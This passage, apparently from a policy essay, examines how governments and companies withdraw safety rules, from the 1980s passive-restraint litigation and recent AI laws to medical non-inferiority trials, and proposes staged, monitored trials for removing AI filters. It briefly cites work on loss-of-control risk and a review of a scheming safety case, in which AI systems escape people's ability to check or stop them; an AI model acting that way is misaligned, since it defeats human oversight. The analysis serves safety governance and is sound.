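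Lee had a good example from 1976, when Secretary of Transportation William Coleman put off mandatory passive restraints because he expected the public to resist them. Coleman planned a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to win people over, but his successor, Brock Adams, dropped it within months and imposed the 1977 rule. Nobody made Adams disprove Coleman's prediction, so Lee asked why the next secretary should have to disprove Adams's.

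The Supreme Court partly accepted this objection. It rejected the lower court's stricter scrutiny and agreed that uncertainty can justify rescission, but said that any presumption was against changes that the evidence on record did not justify. NHTSA therefore had to explain its decision, which is a lighter burden than proving it correct. It could have won with evenly balanced evidence if it had set out the evidence on both sides and dealt with the airbags.

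Lee was less convincing in calling the difference between suspending a rule and rescinding it "a labeling distinction without a substantive difference". Drivers get no protection either way, but an agency that suspends a rule still has to decide what to do with it. A rescinded rule stays rescinded unless someone who wants it back wins a new rulemaking. Coleman's demonstration might also have supplied the evidence on belt use that NHTSA lacked five years later.

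### The rule that followed

The department reconsidered and in July 1984 reinstated the requirement in much the same form. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* describes a phase-in, with passive restraints required in 10 per cent of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986, then 25 and 40 per cent, and all cars from September 1989. Carmakers could still use detachable belts. Secretary Elizabeth Dole considered requiring airbags in every car but declined because they would add about $320 to the price and some buyers feared them. An appeals court upheld this choice in 1986. The department had met the Supreme Court's requirement to consider airbags, even though it decided not to mandate them.

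Dole's rule also set the terms of its own withdrawal. The requirement would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed laws by April 1989 making people wear seat belts. The laws had to meet certain criteria, including a penalty of at least $25, so that token laws would not count. Missouri's penalty was $5, according to LSU Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). The states did not meet the condition, and the requirement took full effect.

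Congress made airbags compulsory in a 1991 law, and NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. Airbags also killed some small children and elderly people, a danger that LSU Law notes was known at the time. By 1999 the government allowed owners to have their airbags disconnected, narrowing the safeguard for the people it endangered while keeping it for everyone else. The lives saved are evidence that airbags were worth requiring, but the court deserves only indirect credit for them, since neither its ruling nor Dole's rule required airbags.

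### Changed policies and people who relied on them

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) made it easier for agencies to defend policy changes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had tolerated isolated swear words on television until 2004, when it decided that even one could be indecent. An appeals court wanted the FCC to show that the new policy served the law at least as well as the old one, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy, that the statute permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it, but it need not persuade a court that these reasons are better than the reasons for the old one.

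The court said an agency must give a fuller explanation when its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. It also read the presumption in State Farm narrowly, as a requirement that agencies explain themselves, and said judges may not weigh the merits of a change for themselves.

Suppose a regulator required a filter after tests showed that it stopped 60 per cent of harmful requests. If the regulator now cares more about wrongly blocked users, it can drop the filter with a fairly brief explanation of the change in priorities. But if it claims that the filter hardly stops anything, it has to explain why its own tests showed otherwise.

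In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both earlier cases to immigration. The DACA policy deferred deportation for about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and made them eligible for benefits such as permission to work. Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke ended it in 2017 because the attorney general considered it unlawful. The legal objection concerned the benefits, so the majority held that Duke should have considered ending them while still deferring deportations. It called her failure to do so the same error as NHTSA's silence on airbags.

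Duke had also failed to ask whether people had come to rely on DACA. The department had to find out how strong that reliance was and weigh it, though it could still have ended the policy. Nine months later Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, offered further reasons for ending DACA. The court refused to consider them because an agency has to defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

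A duty to weigh reliance suits AI rules reasonably well. A school might have chosen a chatbot because federal rules required it to have a filter, and the school would need time to find another chatbot. But if the filter never worked, the school has been relying on false assurance. That justifies warning the school before the rule ends, but does little to justify keeping the rule.

### Leaving a defective rule in force

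Courts face the withdrawal question themselves when they find that a rule is unlawful. The usual remedy is to cancel it, which lawyers call vacatur. Sometimes judges instead send the rule back to the agency for repair and leave it in force in the meantime. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, set out the usual test in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). It has two factors:

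- How serious the rule's defects are, and so how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly.
- How much disruption would follow from an interim change that may itself have to be reversed.

In that case the court left the nuclear regulator's fees in place because the regulator might well be able to justify them, and cancelling them would have meant refunds that it could not recover later. Like the comparison of expected harms for an untested filter, the test considers how likely the existing arrangement is to be right and how much harm a mistaken change would do.

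The same court showed how hard the second factor is to judge. In July 2008 it cancelled the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which limited pollution that drifts from one state into another, after finding "more than several fatal flaws" in it. In December it changed its mind, reasoning that even a flawed rule would preserve some environmental protection until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a lawful one (*North Carolina v. EPA*, D.C. Cir. 2008). Judge Judith Rogers explained that in July the court had expected other measures to make up for some of the lost protection. The parties had since shown that states relied on the rule in their own plans for meeting air quality deadlines, so the loss would be larger than the judges had thought.

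The objection to this remedy is that it removes the pressure to repair the rule. Judge Raymond Randolph argued in 2007 that agencies naturally treat such an order as an indefinite stay of the court's decision. In December 2008 some of the parties asked the D.C. Circuit to set a deadline, and it refused. But it warned the EPA that the reprieve was not indefinite and reminded the parties that they could return to court if the EPA did not act.

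The flawed rule remained in force until the end of 2014, more than six years after the court ruled against it. The EPA issued a replacement in 2011, but opponents challenged it, the D.C. Circuit blocked it, and the Supreme Court did not revive it until 2014. Most of the delay after 2011 therefore came from litigation.

A clearer case of stalling began in 2002, when the D.C. Circuit rejected the legal basis for FCC rules on what telephone companies pay each other for calls to internet providers, but left the rules in force. The FCC offered no new legal basis for six years. In July 2008 the court ordered it to produce one by 5 November or lose the rules, and the FCC produced one on the last day. Both cases are conspicuous, so they cannot show how often agencies stall, but the second suggests that a deadline with a penalty restores much of the pressure to act. A company that keeps a flawed filter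 while its engineers finish the replacement could use the same kind of deadline.

### Whom these rules bind

The cases from State Farm to North Carolina apply the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. The act covers agencies such as a transportation department or a communications regulator, but not Congress or the state legislatures, which can repeal a law without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the act either, so a president can cancel a predecessor's order without the explanation that NHTSA had to give. But if an agency has already turned that order into a binding rule, it must still justify rescinding the rule.

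The act also does not apply to private companies, which run most AI safeguards. A company can switch off a filter or a trained refusal without explaining why, unless a contract or another law requires it, such as the state laws that require reminders that a chatbot is not human. A company that keeps advertising a protection it has removed may also be deceiving its customers, which consumer law forbids. But companies have no general duty to consider repairing a safeguard before removing it, or to weigh their users' reliance on it.

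State Farm did not apply to most of the AI rules that governments have cancelled or delayed so far, because those rules came from presidents and legislatures. It is still a useful standard for judging the cancellations and delays.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about the models' training and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump's order criticised Biden's policies in general terms and gave no reason specific to AI.

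Three days later, Trump gave a reason in Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He asked officials for an action plan within 180 days and told agencies to find measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, then suspend, revise or rescind them. The administration published the plan in July.

One of the two main parts of Biden's AI policy was replaced, and the other was withdrawn. Rules for the government's own use of AI stayed in place until April 2025, when the White House budget office issued new ones that still required testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. The reporting duty for developers ended on the new administration's first day, with no replacement ready. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finished it. If it had, it would have needed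 to give a reasoned explanation for rescinding the regulation.

Voluntary arrangements covered part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models, and the institute continued under a new name. California's SB 53 made some reporting compulsory again in January 2026, almost a year after the revocation, but the reports go to the state.

Revoking the reporting duty would have been hard to defend under the State Farm standard. The innovation argument might justify lighter reporting or exemptions for smaller developers, but neither order discussed these options. The duty also produced evidence, and the reasoning of Casper and colleagues suggests that such rules should be among the last withdrawn.

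### The delay of the EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies, whose standards were late.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, gives two reasons for the change. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the procedures for checking that systems comply. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. EU treaties require lawmakers to state such reasons. Leaseurope (2026), a federation of leasing companies, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six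 days before the original deadline.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it cited the same missing standards and authorities and warned of higher costs for business. It wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates above. The final law has only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around them, and the standards bodies cannot delay the duties further by working slowly. But the duties could start before the standards are ready, which is the problem the delay was meant to solve.

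Lawmakers had no substitute for the high-risk duties, but much of the act continued to apply. Its bans on certain practices and its duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, and most transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* found that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans. The new bans cover systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Existing laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety also cover some of the harms.

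This delay comes much closer than the American revocation to what the justices wanted from NHTSA. Lawmakers identified a specific defect and postponed the duties it affected while others worked on fixing it. But the act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly, so the delay permanently leaves more systems exempt.

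In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give their reasons, EU lawmakers say the changes ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That is doubtful for the 16 months in which duties that would otherwise have covered stand-alone systems do not apply. How much protection the public lost depends on how well companies could have complied without standards, and nobody measured that.

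### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025. That August they moved the start to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported, and a working group tried again to revise the law.

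Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. A federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a technology company. On 14 May, before the law had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Critics had objected mainly to its cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, describes fears that companies would avoid doing business in the state. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the federal government and Polis also criticized the law's breadth. These were predictions, like NHTSA's forecast about belts, and the state had no experience with the law to check them against.

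Colorado legislators passed a much narrower substitute in the same act that repealed the old law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Companies must meet documentation duties and give consumers certain rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. Nobody has tested whether either law prevents discrimination.

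Neither law was in effect in the second half of 2026. During that gap, people could still use ordinary civil rights law, which forbids discrimination in hiring or housing whether or not a computer is involved. The gap may last longer than planned. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that the stay on enforcement also covers the new law until the court rules on a motion that xAI will file after the state completes its regulations.

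The loss of the impact assessments matters most for later decisions, because without them Colorado will find it harder to learn whether the narrower law is enough. Someone refused a job by an algorithm usually cannot see how it treated other applicants. Under the assessment requirement, companies would have had to look for patterns in that treatment every year. The legislature could have dropped the duty of care but kept the assessments for large companies.

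### Federal moves to displace state laws

Congress can also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules. The ban would have withdrawn state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

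Trump returned to the idea in an executive order of December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress, and criticised Colorado's law by name. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order itself left the state laws in force while officials prepared the framework.

Later proposals would limit state AI laws but impose federal duties in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption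 of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft went further on safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

These drafts are closer to a replacement than the 2025 ban was, but federal duties will not protect anyone until they are in operation. Agencies may need years to write the regulations and hire staff. If state laws lapse when the president signs the bill, the gap could be long even with a strong substitute. Congress could avoid it by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one is in operation, much as the D.C. Circuit did with the clean-air rule. Companies would wait somewhat longer for uniform rules, but the case for those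 rules does not depend on having a gap.

### Changing a published safety framework

Two of the state laws at risk from preemption come closest to imposing a State Farm duty on AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

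New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it requires large developers that materially change their framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The duty to justify a change is weaker in three ways than the one NHTSA faced. The developer can make the change first and explain it afterwards. It does not have to consider repairing the old safeguard or show that something else now does its job. The laws also do not provide for a court to decide whether the justification is good, so a developer could probably comply with a short statement that competitors had moved ahead. The requirement to publish still gives journalists, customers and legislators something to criticise, and it makes a silent withdrawal unlawful.

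What the law requires also depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the developer has promised a particular filter on biology questions, it cannot drop the filter without breaking the law or publicly changing the framework. If it has promised only "appropriate safeguards", its engineers can switch the filter off without changing the text. A developer that wants to be free to remove safeguards therefore has a reason to write vaguely.

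Both laws also apply only to catastrophes, which California defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They don't cover warnings about medical advice, labels on AI-generated pictures, or rules on how chatbots talk to teenagers about guns. A company that withdraws a safeguard like these usually doesn't have to explain why.

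## Trials of withdrawal and how they would apply to AI

NHTSA cancelled its passive-restraint rule without knowing how many drivers would have left automatic belts attached. Hospitals face similar uncertainty about established treatments. To reduce it, medical researchers run trials in which they stop a treatment for some patients and compare them with others who continue it. AI companies could test withdrawing a filter or a warning in much the same way, if the harm it prevents is common enough to measure.

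### Why removal needs its own kind of trial

A trial of a new drug usually tests whether it is better than the present treatment. If the trial is too small to detect a benefit, the drug fails and patients keep the treatment they had. Removing an old practice is different, partly because doctors may have adopted it without any trial, in which case nobody knows how much good it does. The people who want to end it also usually hope for fewer side effects or lower costs, with patients' health staying about the same.

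An ordinary trial cannot confirm that hope, because a result of "no significant difference" can mean either that the two groups fared alike or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that recruiting fewer people makes this result more likely without making the treatments any more alike.

Suppose one in 1,000 conversations with a chatbot leads to harm while its filter is on, and switching the filter off would double that rate. A company that compared 5,000 conversations of each kind would expect five harms with the filter on and ten with it off. A standard significance test would miss a difference of that size about three times in four. Medical researchers have often mistaken a non-significant result for evidence that two treatments are equivalent. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a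 review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant result.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by no more than a fixed amount, called the margin. Researchers choose the margin before the trial. Afterwards they calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If even the worst end of the interval is within the margin, the new arrangement is non-inferior. If the whole interval is beyond the margin, it is inferior. If the interval includes the margin, the trial is inconclusive. A small trial produces a wide interval and will usually fail to show non-inferiority, so the default is to keep the existing practice when evidence is lacking.

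The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority at 2.5 per cent. It also warns that carelessness is especially dangerous in these trials because it makes two treatments look more alike. Suppose that withdrawing a filter really adds 0.3 harms per 1,000 conversations and the non-inferiority margin is 0.2. If reviewers recognise only half the harms in each group, they will measure an increase of 0.15, and the withdrawal could pass. A company could guard against this by planting known harmful conversations among those the reviewers read and checking how many they find.

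### Who should set the margin

Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, think "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name for these trials, and ask to whom the inferiority is acceptable. Most of the trial plans they reviewed copied the margin from earlier studies or gave no reason for it. They argue that patients should judge what is acceptable, because patients bear the risk and enjoy any benefits. *Non-Inferiority Trials* found that the share of trials using patients' values to justify the margin rose from 0.3 per cent of those published in 2014 to 20.7 per cent of those published in 2019.

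The margin should be narrow enough to rule out a harmful withdrawal, but not so narrow that it protects the old practice and whoever sells it. Willems and colleagues are advising on a trial that plans to recruit 3,595 heart attack survivors who would normally receive an implanted defibrillator, and to give the device to only some of them. They estimate that the trial could find going without a defibrillator non-inferior even if about 5.26 per cent of patients without one died each year, compared with 4.75 per cent of patients with one. Allowing for some extra deaths can be defensible because the devices also cause infections and other serious complications, and most never deliver a needed shock.

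For an AI trial, the expected-cost comparison offers a starting point for choosing the margin. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocks about 10 in every 1,000 conversations. If preventing one harm is worth 200 wrongful blocks, the owner should accept at most 0.05 extra harms per 1,000 conversations in return for ending those blocks. A margin of 0.2 would make sense only if the owner thought preventing one harm was worth 50 wrongful blocks. The company should not choose the margin alone, since it gains from annoying fewer customers. A panel that included users, outside experts and people the harm might affect would be more credible, particularly if it published the margin before the trial began.

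### Removing a hospital service ward by ward

Many hospitals provide physiotherapy, social work and other "allied health" services at weekends. Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, found no earlier randomised trial of whether this helped patients on acute wards. They ran two of their own on 12 wards in two Melbourne hospitals, with about 27,500 patients in total.

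In the first trial, each hospital withdrew the weekend service from one more ward every month, in random order, until no ward in the study had it. In the second, the hospitals brought back a redesigned service in the same way. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Comparing wards with and without the service in the same month lets them separate the effect of withdrawal from changes that affect the whole hospital, such as a bad winter.

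Hospital administrators and managers set the margins beforehand. They would accept increases of up to one day in the average stay and up to two percentage points in the share of patients who stayed longer than expected, the share who returned unplanned within 28 days, and the share who suffered an adverse event such as a fall or death. They agreed rules for stopping the trials early, and a committee of senior clinicians from outside the research team monitored the data. Staff could still call in a therapist at the weekend for a patient who met agreed criteria, and did so 28 times, most often to check mobility after a fall.

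The first trial did not show that withdrawal was safe. Patients without the weekend service stayed an estimated 1.3 days longer, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.8 days that included the one-day margin. The results for the other three outcomes were also uncertain. In the second trial, by contrast, having no weekend service was non-inferior to the redesigned service on all four outcomes, and patients without a weekend service had stays 1.6 days shorter.

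Haines and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict. In the first trial, most of the months without a service fell in winter, when hospitals admit more people with infections. Staff also needed time to adapt to each change. When the researchers left out each ward's first month after the withdrawal, the increase in the average stay fell to 0.3 days, well within the margin. However, they added this analysis only after peer reviewers suggested it, and the other three outcomes remained uncertain.

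The adverse-event measure also combined falls with deaths. In the first trial, 1.8 per cent of patients died with the service and 2.5 per cent without it. These raw figures are not adjusted for the season, and the rates in the second trial were almost equal. Even so, a company testing the removal of a filter would be wise to report its worst outcomes separately.

The trials are good evidence against the redesigned service, at least when it was new, but they leave open whether the original one did some good. Their answer is therefore less clear than Sheikh (2017) thought in the commentary *Decommissioning care*. The design is still valuable because it tests both removal and reinstatement. If harm rises when a safeguard is removed and falls when it is restored, the safeguard is a more likely explanation than coincidence. Such trials also need local support, and a third hospital did not take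 part because of opposition there.

### Stopping beta-blockers after a heart attack

Unlike the weekend service, beta-blockers had strong evidence behind them. Large trials found that these drugs, which reduce the heart's workload, saved lives after a heart attack. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of those trials took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed other modern drugs. The evidence for an AI filter may likewise be sound but out of date if the filter was tested with an earlier model.

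In the French ABYSS trial, Silvain, Cayla and colleagues randomly assigned 3,698 patients to stop or continue beta-blockers a median of 2.9 years after their last heart attack (*Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction*, 2024). All the patients' hearts still pumped reasonably well. The main outcome combined death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart or circulation problems, with a non-inferiority margin of three percentage points.

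Over a median of three years, 23.8 per cent of patients who stopped had one of these events, compared with 21.1 per cent of those who continued. The difference of 2.8 percentage points was just inside the margin, but the confidence interval reached 5.5 points, so the researchers could not call stopping non-inferior. Improving patients' quality of life was one of the main reasons to consider stopping, but stopping did not improve it.

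A later Korean trial, SMART-DECISION, came to the opposite conclusion. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports on 2,540 stable patients who had taken the drugs for at least a year. Of those who stopped, 58 died, had a heart attack or were admitted for heart failure, compared with 74 of those who continued. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, was 0.80, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.13. The upper end of that interval was below the margin of 1.4, so stopping was non-inferior.

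Part of the explanation is that the researchers counted hospital admissions. In ABYSS, 18.9 per cent of patients who stopped the drug went into hospital for heart or circulation problems, compared with 16.6 per cent of those who continued (American College of Cardiology, 2024), and this gap accounts for most of the overall difference. Everyone knew who had stopped, and Cosentino and colleagues note that this knowledge can influence admissions more easily than deaths. For example, a doctor may be quicker to admit a patient who has just stopped taking a heart drug.

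The two trials also used different margins. The hazard ratio in ABYSS was 1.16, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.33, so its result would have met the Korean margin of 1.4 even though patients who stopped did measurably worse. But ratios can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the Korean trial, a ratio of 1.4 would have meant roughly 3.4 extra events per 100 patients over four years, close to the French margin of three. An AI company should therefore state its margin as a number of extra harms as well as a ratio.

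In a pooled analysis of the two trials, presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026, Cosentino and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.09 for the broad outcome (interval 0.97 to 1.24). The upper limit was just below the margin of 1.25, so stopping narrowly passed. For deaths, heart attacks and admissions for heart failure, the ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.83 to 1.23). This is fairly good evidence that stable patients can stop, though a small increase in harm is still possible.

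Trials of starting beta-blockers suggest where to narrow their use. An analysis of 17,801 patients whose hearts pumped normally found no benefit, while one of 1,885 patients with mildly weakened hearts found about 25 per cent fewer deaths, heart attacks and cases of heart failure among those given the drugs. Cosentino and colleagues warn against treating starting and stopping as the same question, because researchers have tested them in different settings. The distinction also matters for AI, because existing users may have adapted to a safeguard. A finding that new users ignore a warning does not establish what will happen if it is removed for people who have relied on it for years.

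### When the old practice was doing harm

Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors treated the extra beats with drugs. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* says they did this in hospitals for two decades without evidence from trials. The treatment appeared to work because the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

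The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients who first tried one or more of three drugs. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to an active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

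Every patient in the comparison had shown the improvement doctors were looking for, yet the drugs caused about 47 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated over ten months. Doctors who kept prescribing them because nobody had proved it safe to stop were therefore taking the greater risk.

AI companies also rely on warning signs, such as the number of harmful requests that reach a model. If a chatbot ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, the number of long conversations about suicide would fall to almost nothing, but deaths could rise because some people might lose a source of help. The company could not detect that rise by counting conversations. The same caution applies to a replacement that scores better on a benchmark, since the score may predict harm as poorly as the drugs' effect on extra heartbeats predicted their effect on survival.

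CAST tested particular drugs in particular patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended CAST's findings to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. Similarly, a trial that finds one warning harmful in one product is a reason to test other warnings, but not to withdraw them all.

### How many conversations a trial would need

The usual formula for a non-inferiority trial that compares two rates is

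n = (z_α + z_β)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ²

Here *n* is the number of conversations in each group, or arm, *p* is the rate of harm expected in both arms, and δ is the margin. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. z_α is 1.96 for a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a withdrawal that raises the rate of harm by the full margin. z_β is 1.28 for a 90 per cent chance of passing a withdrawal that makes no difference, known as 90 per cent power. The square of their sum is about 10.5.

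The table applies the formula with a margin of one fifth of the existing rate.

| Rate of harm with the safeguard | Margin | Conversations in each arm | Harms expected in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 1,000 | 52,000 | 520 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 | 525,000 | 525 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 in 1 million | 525 million | 525 |

A trial of this precision needs more conversations when the harm is rarer, but the number of harms it needs hardly changes. It is more than 1,000 across the two arms. That may be tolerable if the harm is a rude answer. If the harm is a successful fraud, the company would have to explain why it watched without intervening. No ethical trial is possible if the harm is a mass poisoning, however many users the company has.

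For common harms, a large service has enough traffic for a trial. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have the 1.05 million it needs for the middle row in about two and a half hours. It is harder to find out which of those conversations led to harm, because much of the harm happens after the user has closed the chat. Reading every conversation would also be expensive, and an automated judge makes errors.

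A stricter margin quickly increases the number of conversations needed, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. The margin of 0.05 per 1,000, which came from valuing one harm at 200 wrongful blocks, would require 8.4 million conversations in each arm. The formula treats conversations as independent, although one person may have dozens of similar ones. If each user contributes 20 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.05, the trial needs nearly twice as many conversations, which for the middle row means about 51,000 users in each arm.

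The formula does not work for outcomes that have never happened, but the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common they are. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent conversations, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. This is because an event with rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of not appearing, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 10 million conversations without a catastrophe, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10 million. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would then average three catastrophes a day. Similarly, a year without a catastrophe is compatible with an average of up to three a year. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same and that someone would have noticed a catastrophe. Neither assumption is safe with AI, since one published jailbreak can change the risk overnight.

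Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, discuss an extreme case in which people can no longer reliably check or stop what AI systems do inside a company. No such catastrophe has occurred, and they conclude that there is no sound way yet to estimate its probability. If a company withdrew a safeguard against it, a year without incident would not establish non-inferiority.

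### Shadow running

A company can learn a good deal without removing the old filter. It can shadow run a new filter alongside it and have reviewers concentrate on the requests that only one of the filters would block. The reviewers should not know which filter would block each request.

This method is especially good for finding false alarms, because all of them are among the blocked requests. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read 1,000 requests that the old filter blocked would find about 994 harmless ones. Misses are much harder to find, because only about one in 25,000 of the requests that the old filter passes is harmful. The new filter will flag some of these harmful requests, but shadow running will not find the ones that both filters miss.

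Shadow running also cannot show how people react. When the old filter blocks a request, nobody learns what the model would have answered or how the user would have used the answer. A warning has no effect in shadow mode because users don't see it. Shadow running is therefore a sensible first step when replacing a safeguard, but much less useful when withdrawing one completely.

### Staged removal and random assignment

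To find out what happens without a safeguard, a company has to remove it for somebody. It could adapt the Melbourne design as follows:

1. Divide users into groups that rarely affect one another, such as business customers or countries.
2. Count harms in every group for long enough to establish the usual rates.
3. Remove the safeguard from one group at a time, in random order, and keep counting in all of them.
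4. Keep it throughout for requests that experts consider too dangerous to include.
5. Set aside the first weeks after each removal and analyse them separately, because users and staff may still be adapting.
6. Restore the safeguard in some groups and check whether harms fall again.

Withdrawing a safeguard from one group at a time suits rules that apply to whole groups. A legislature could let a reporting duty lapse in one sector before another, and a company could drop a rule in one product first. This method also suits safeguards whose effects spread between users, such as labels on images that people share.

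Determined attackers may weaken this design by moving to wherever the filter is off. Harms would then rise in the unprotected group and fall elsewhere, so the trial would exaggerate the danger of withdrawing the filter completely. With only a few groups, one unusual customer could also distort the result.

Randomly assigning individual users gives a cleaner comparison, because with thousands of people in each arm, the arms will be alike on average. The company should assign users rather than conversations, because otherwise someone blocked by the filter could open a new chat and land in the arm without one. This design is probably best for warnings and for common, reversible harms, such as wrong answers that users can report in a follow-up survey. It is a poor choice if people in one arm can pass what they learn to people in the other.

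### A rule for restoring the safeguard

Any trial that removes a safeguard needs a rule for putting it back. Suppose a group without the filter has 100,000 conversations a week. At the usual rate of one harm in 1,000 conversations, the company would expect about 100 harms a week. It could decide in advance to restore the filter after any week with more than 130 harms. Chance alone would trigger this rule in fewer than one week in 400, while a 50 per cent increase in harm would trigger it in about 95 per cent of weeks. For more serious harms, a single case could be enough to restore it.

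The rule works only if the company learns of harms quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which released faulty software in 2012 and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. A weekly count would have been useless in that case. If an AI agent can act as fast as trading software, the company should remove the safeguard only if an automatic check can restore it within seconds.

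The plan for a withdrawal trial should also name the person who can end it, and ideally that person would have no stake in the new product. Carlucci and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of AI developers and found a named role that could expand the use of a model, but none that could cut it back. Companies may have given someone the authority to cut back use without publishing it.

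### Rare catastrophes and tests by experts

A stopping rule does not protect against irreversible harm, because it ends the trial only after harm has occurred. To test a filter against biological weapons, the company should leave the filter on for the public and have experts attack a copy of the system in a closed setting, with and without the filter.

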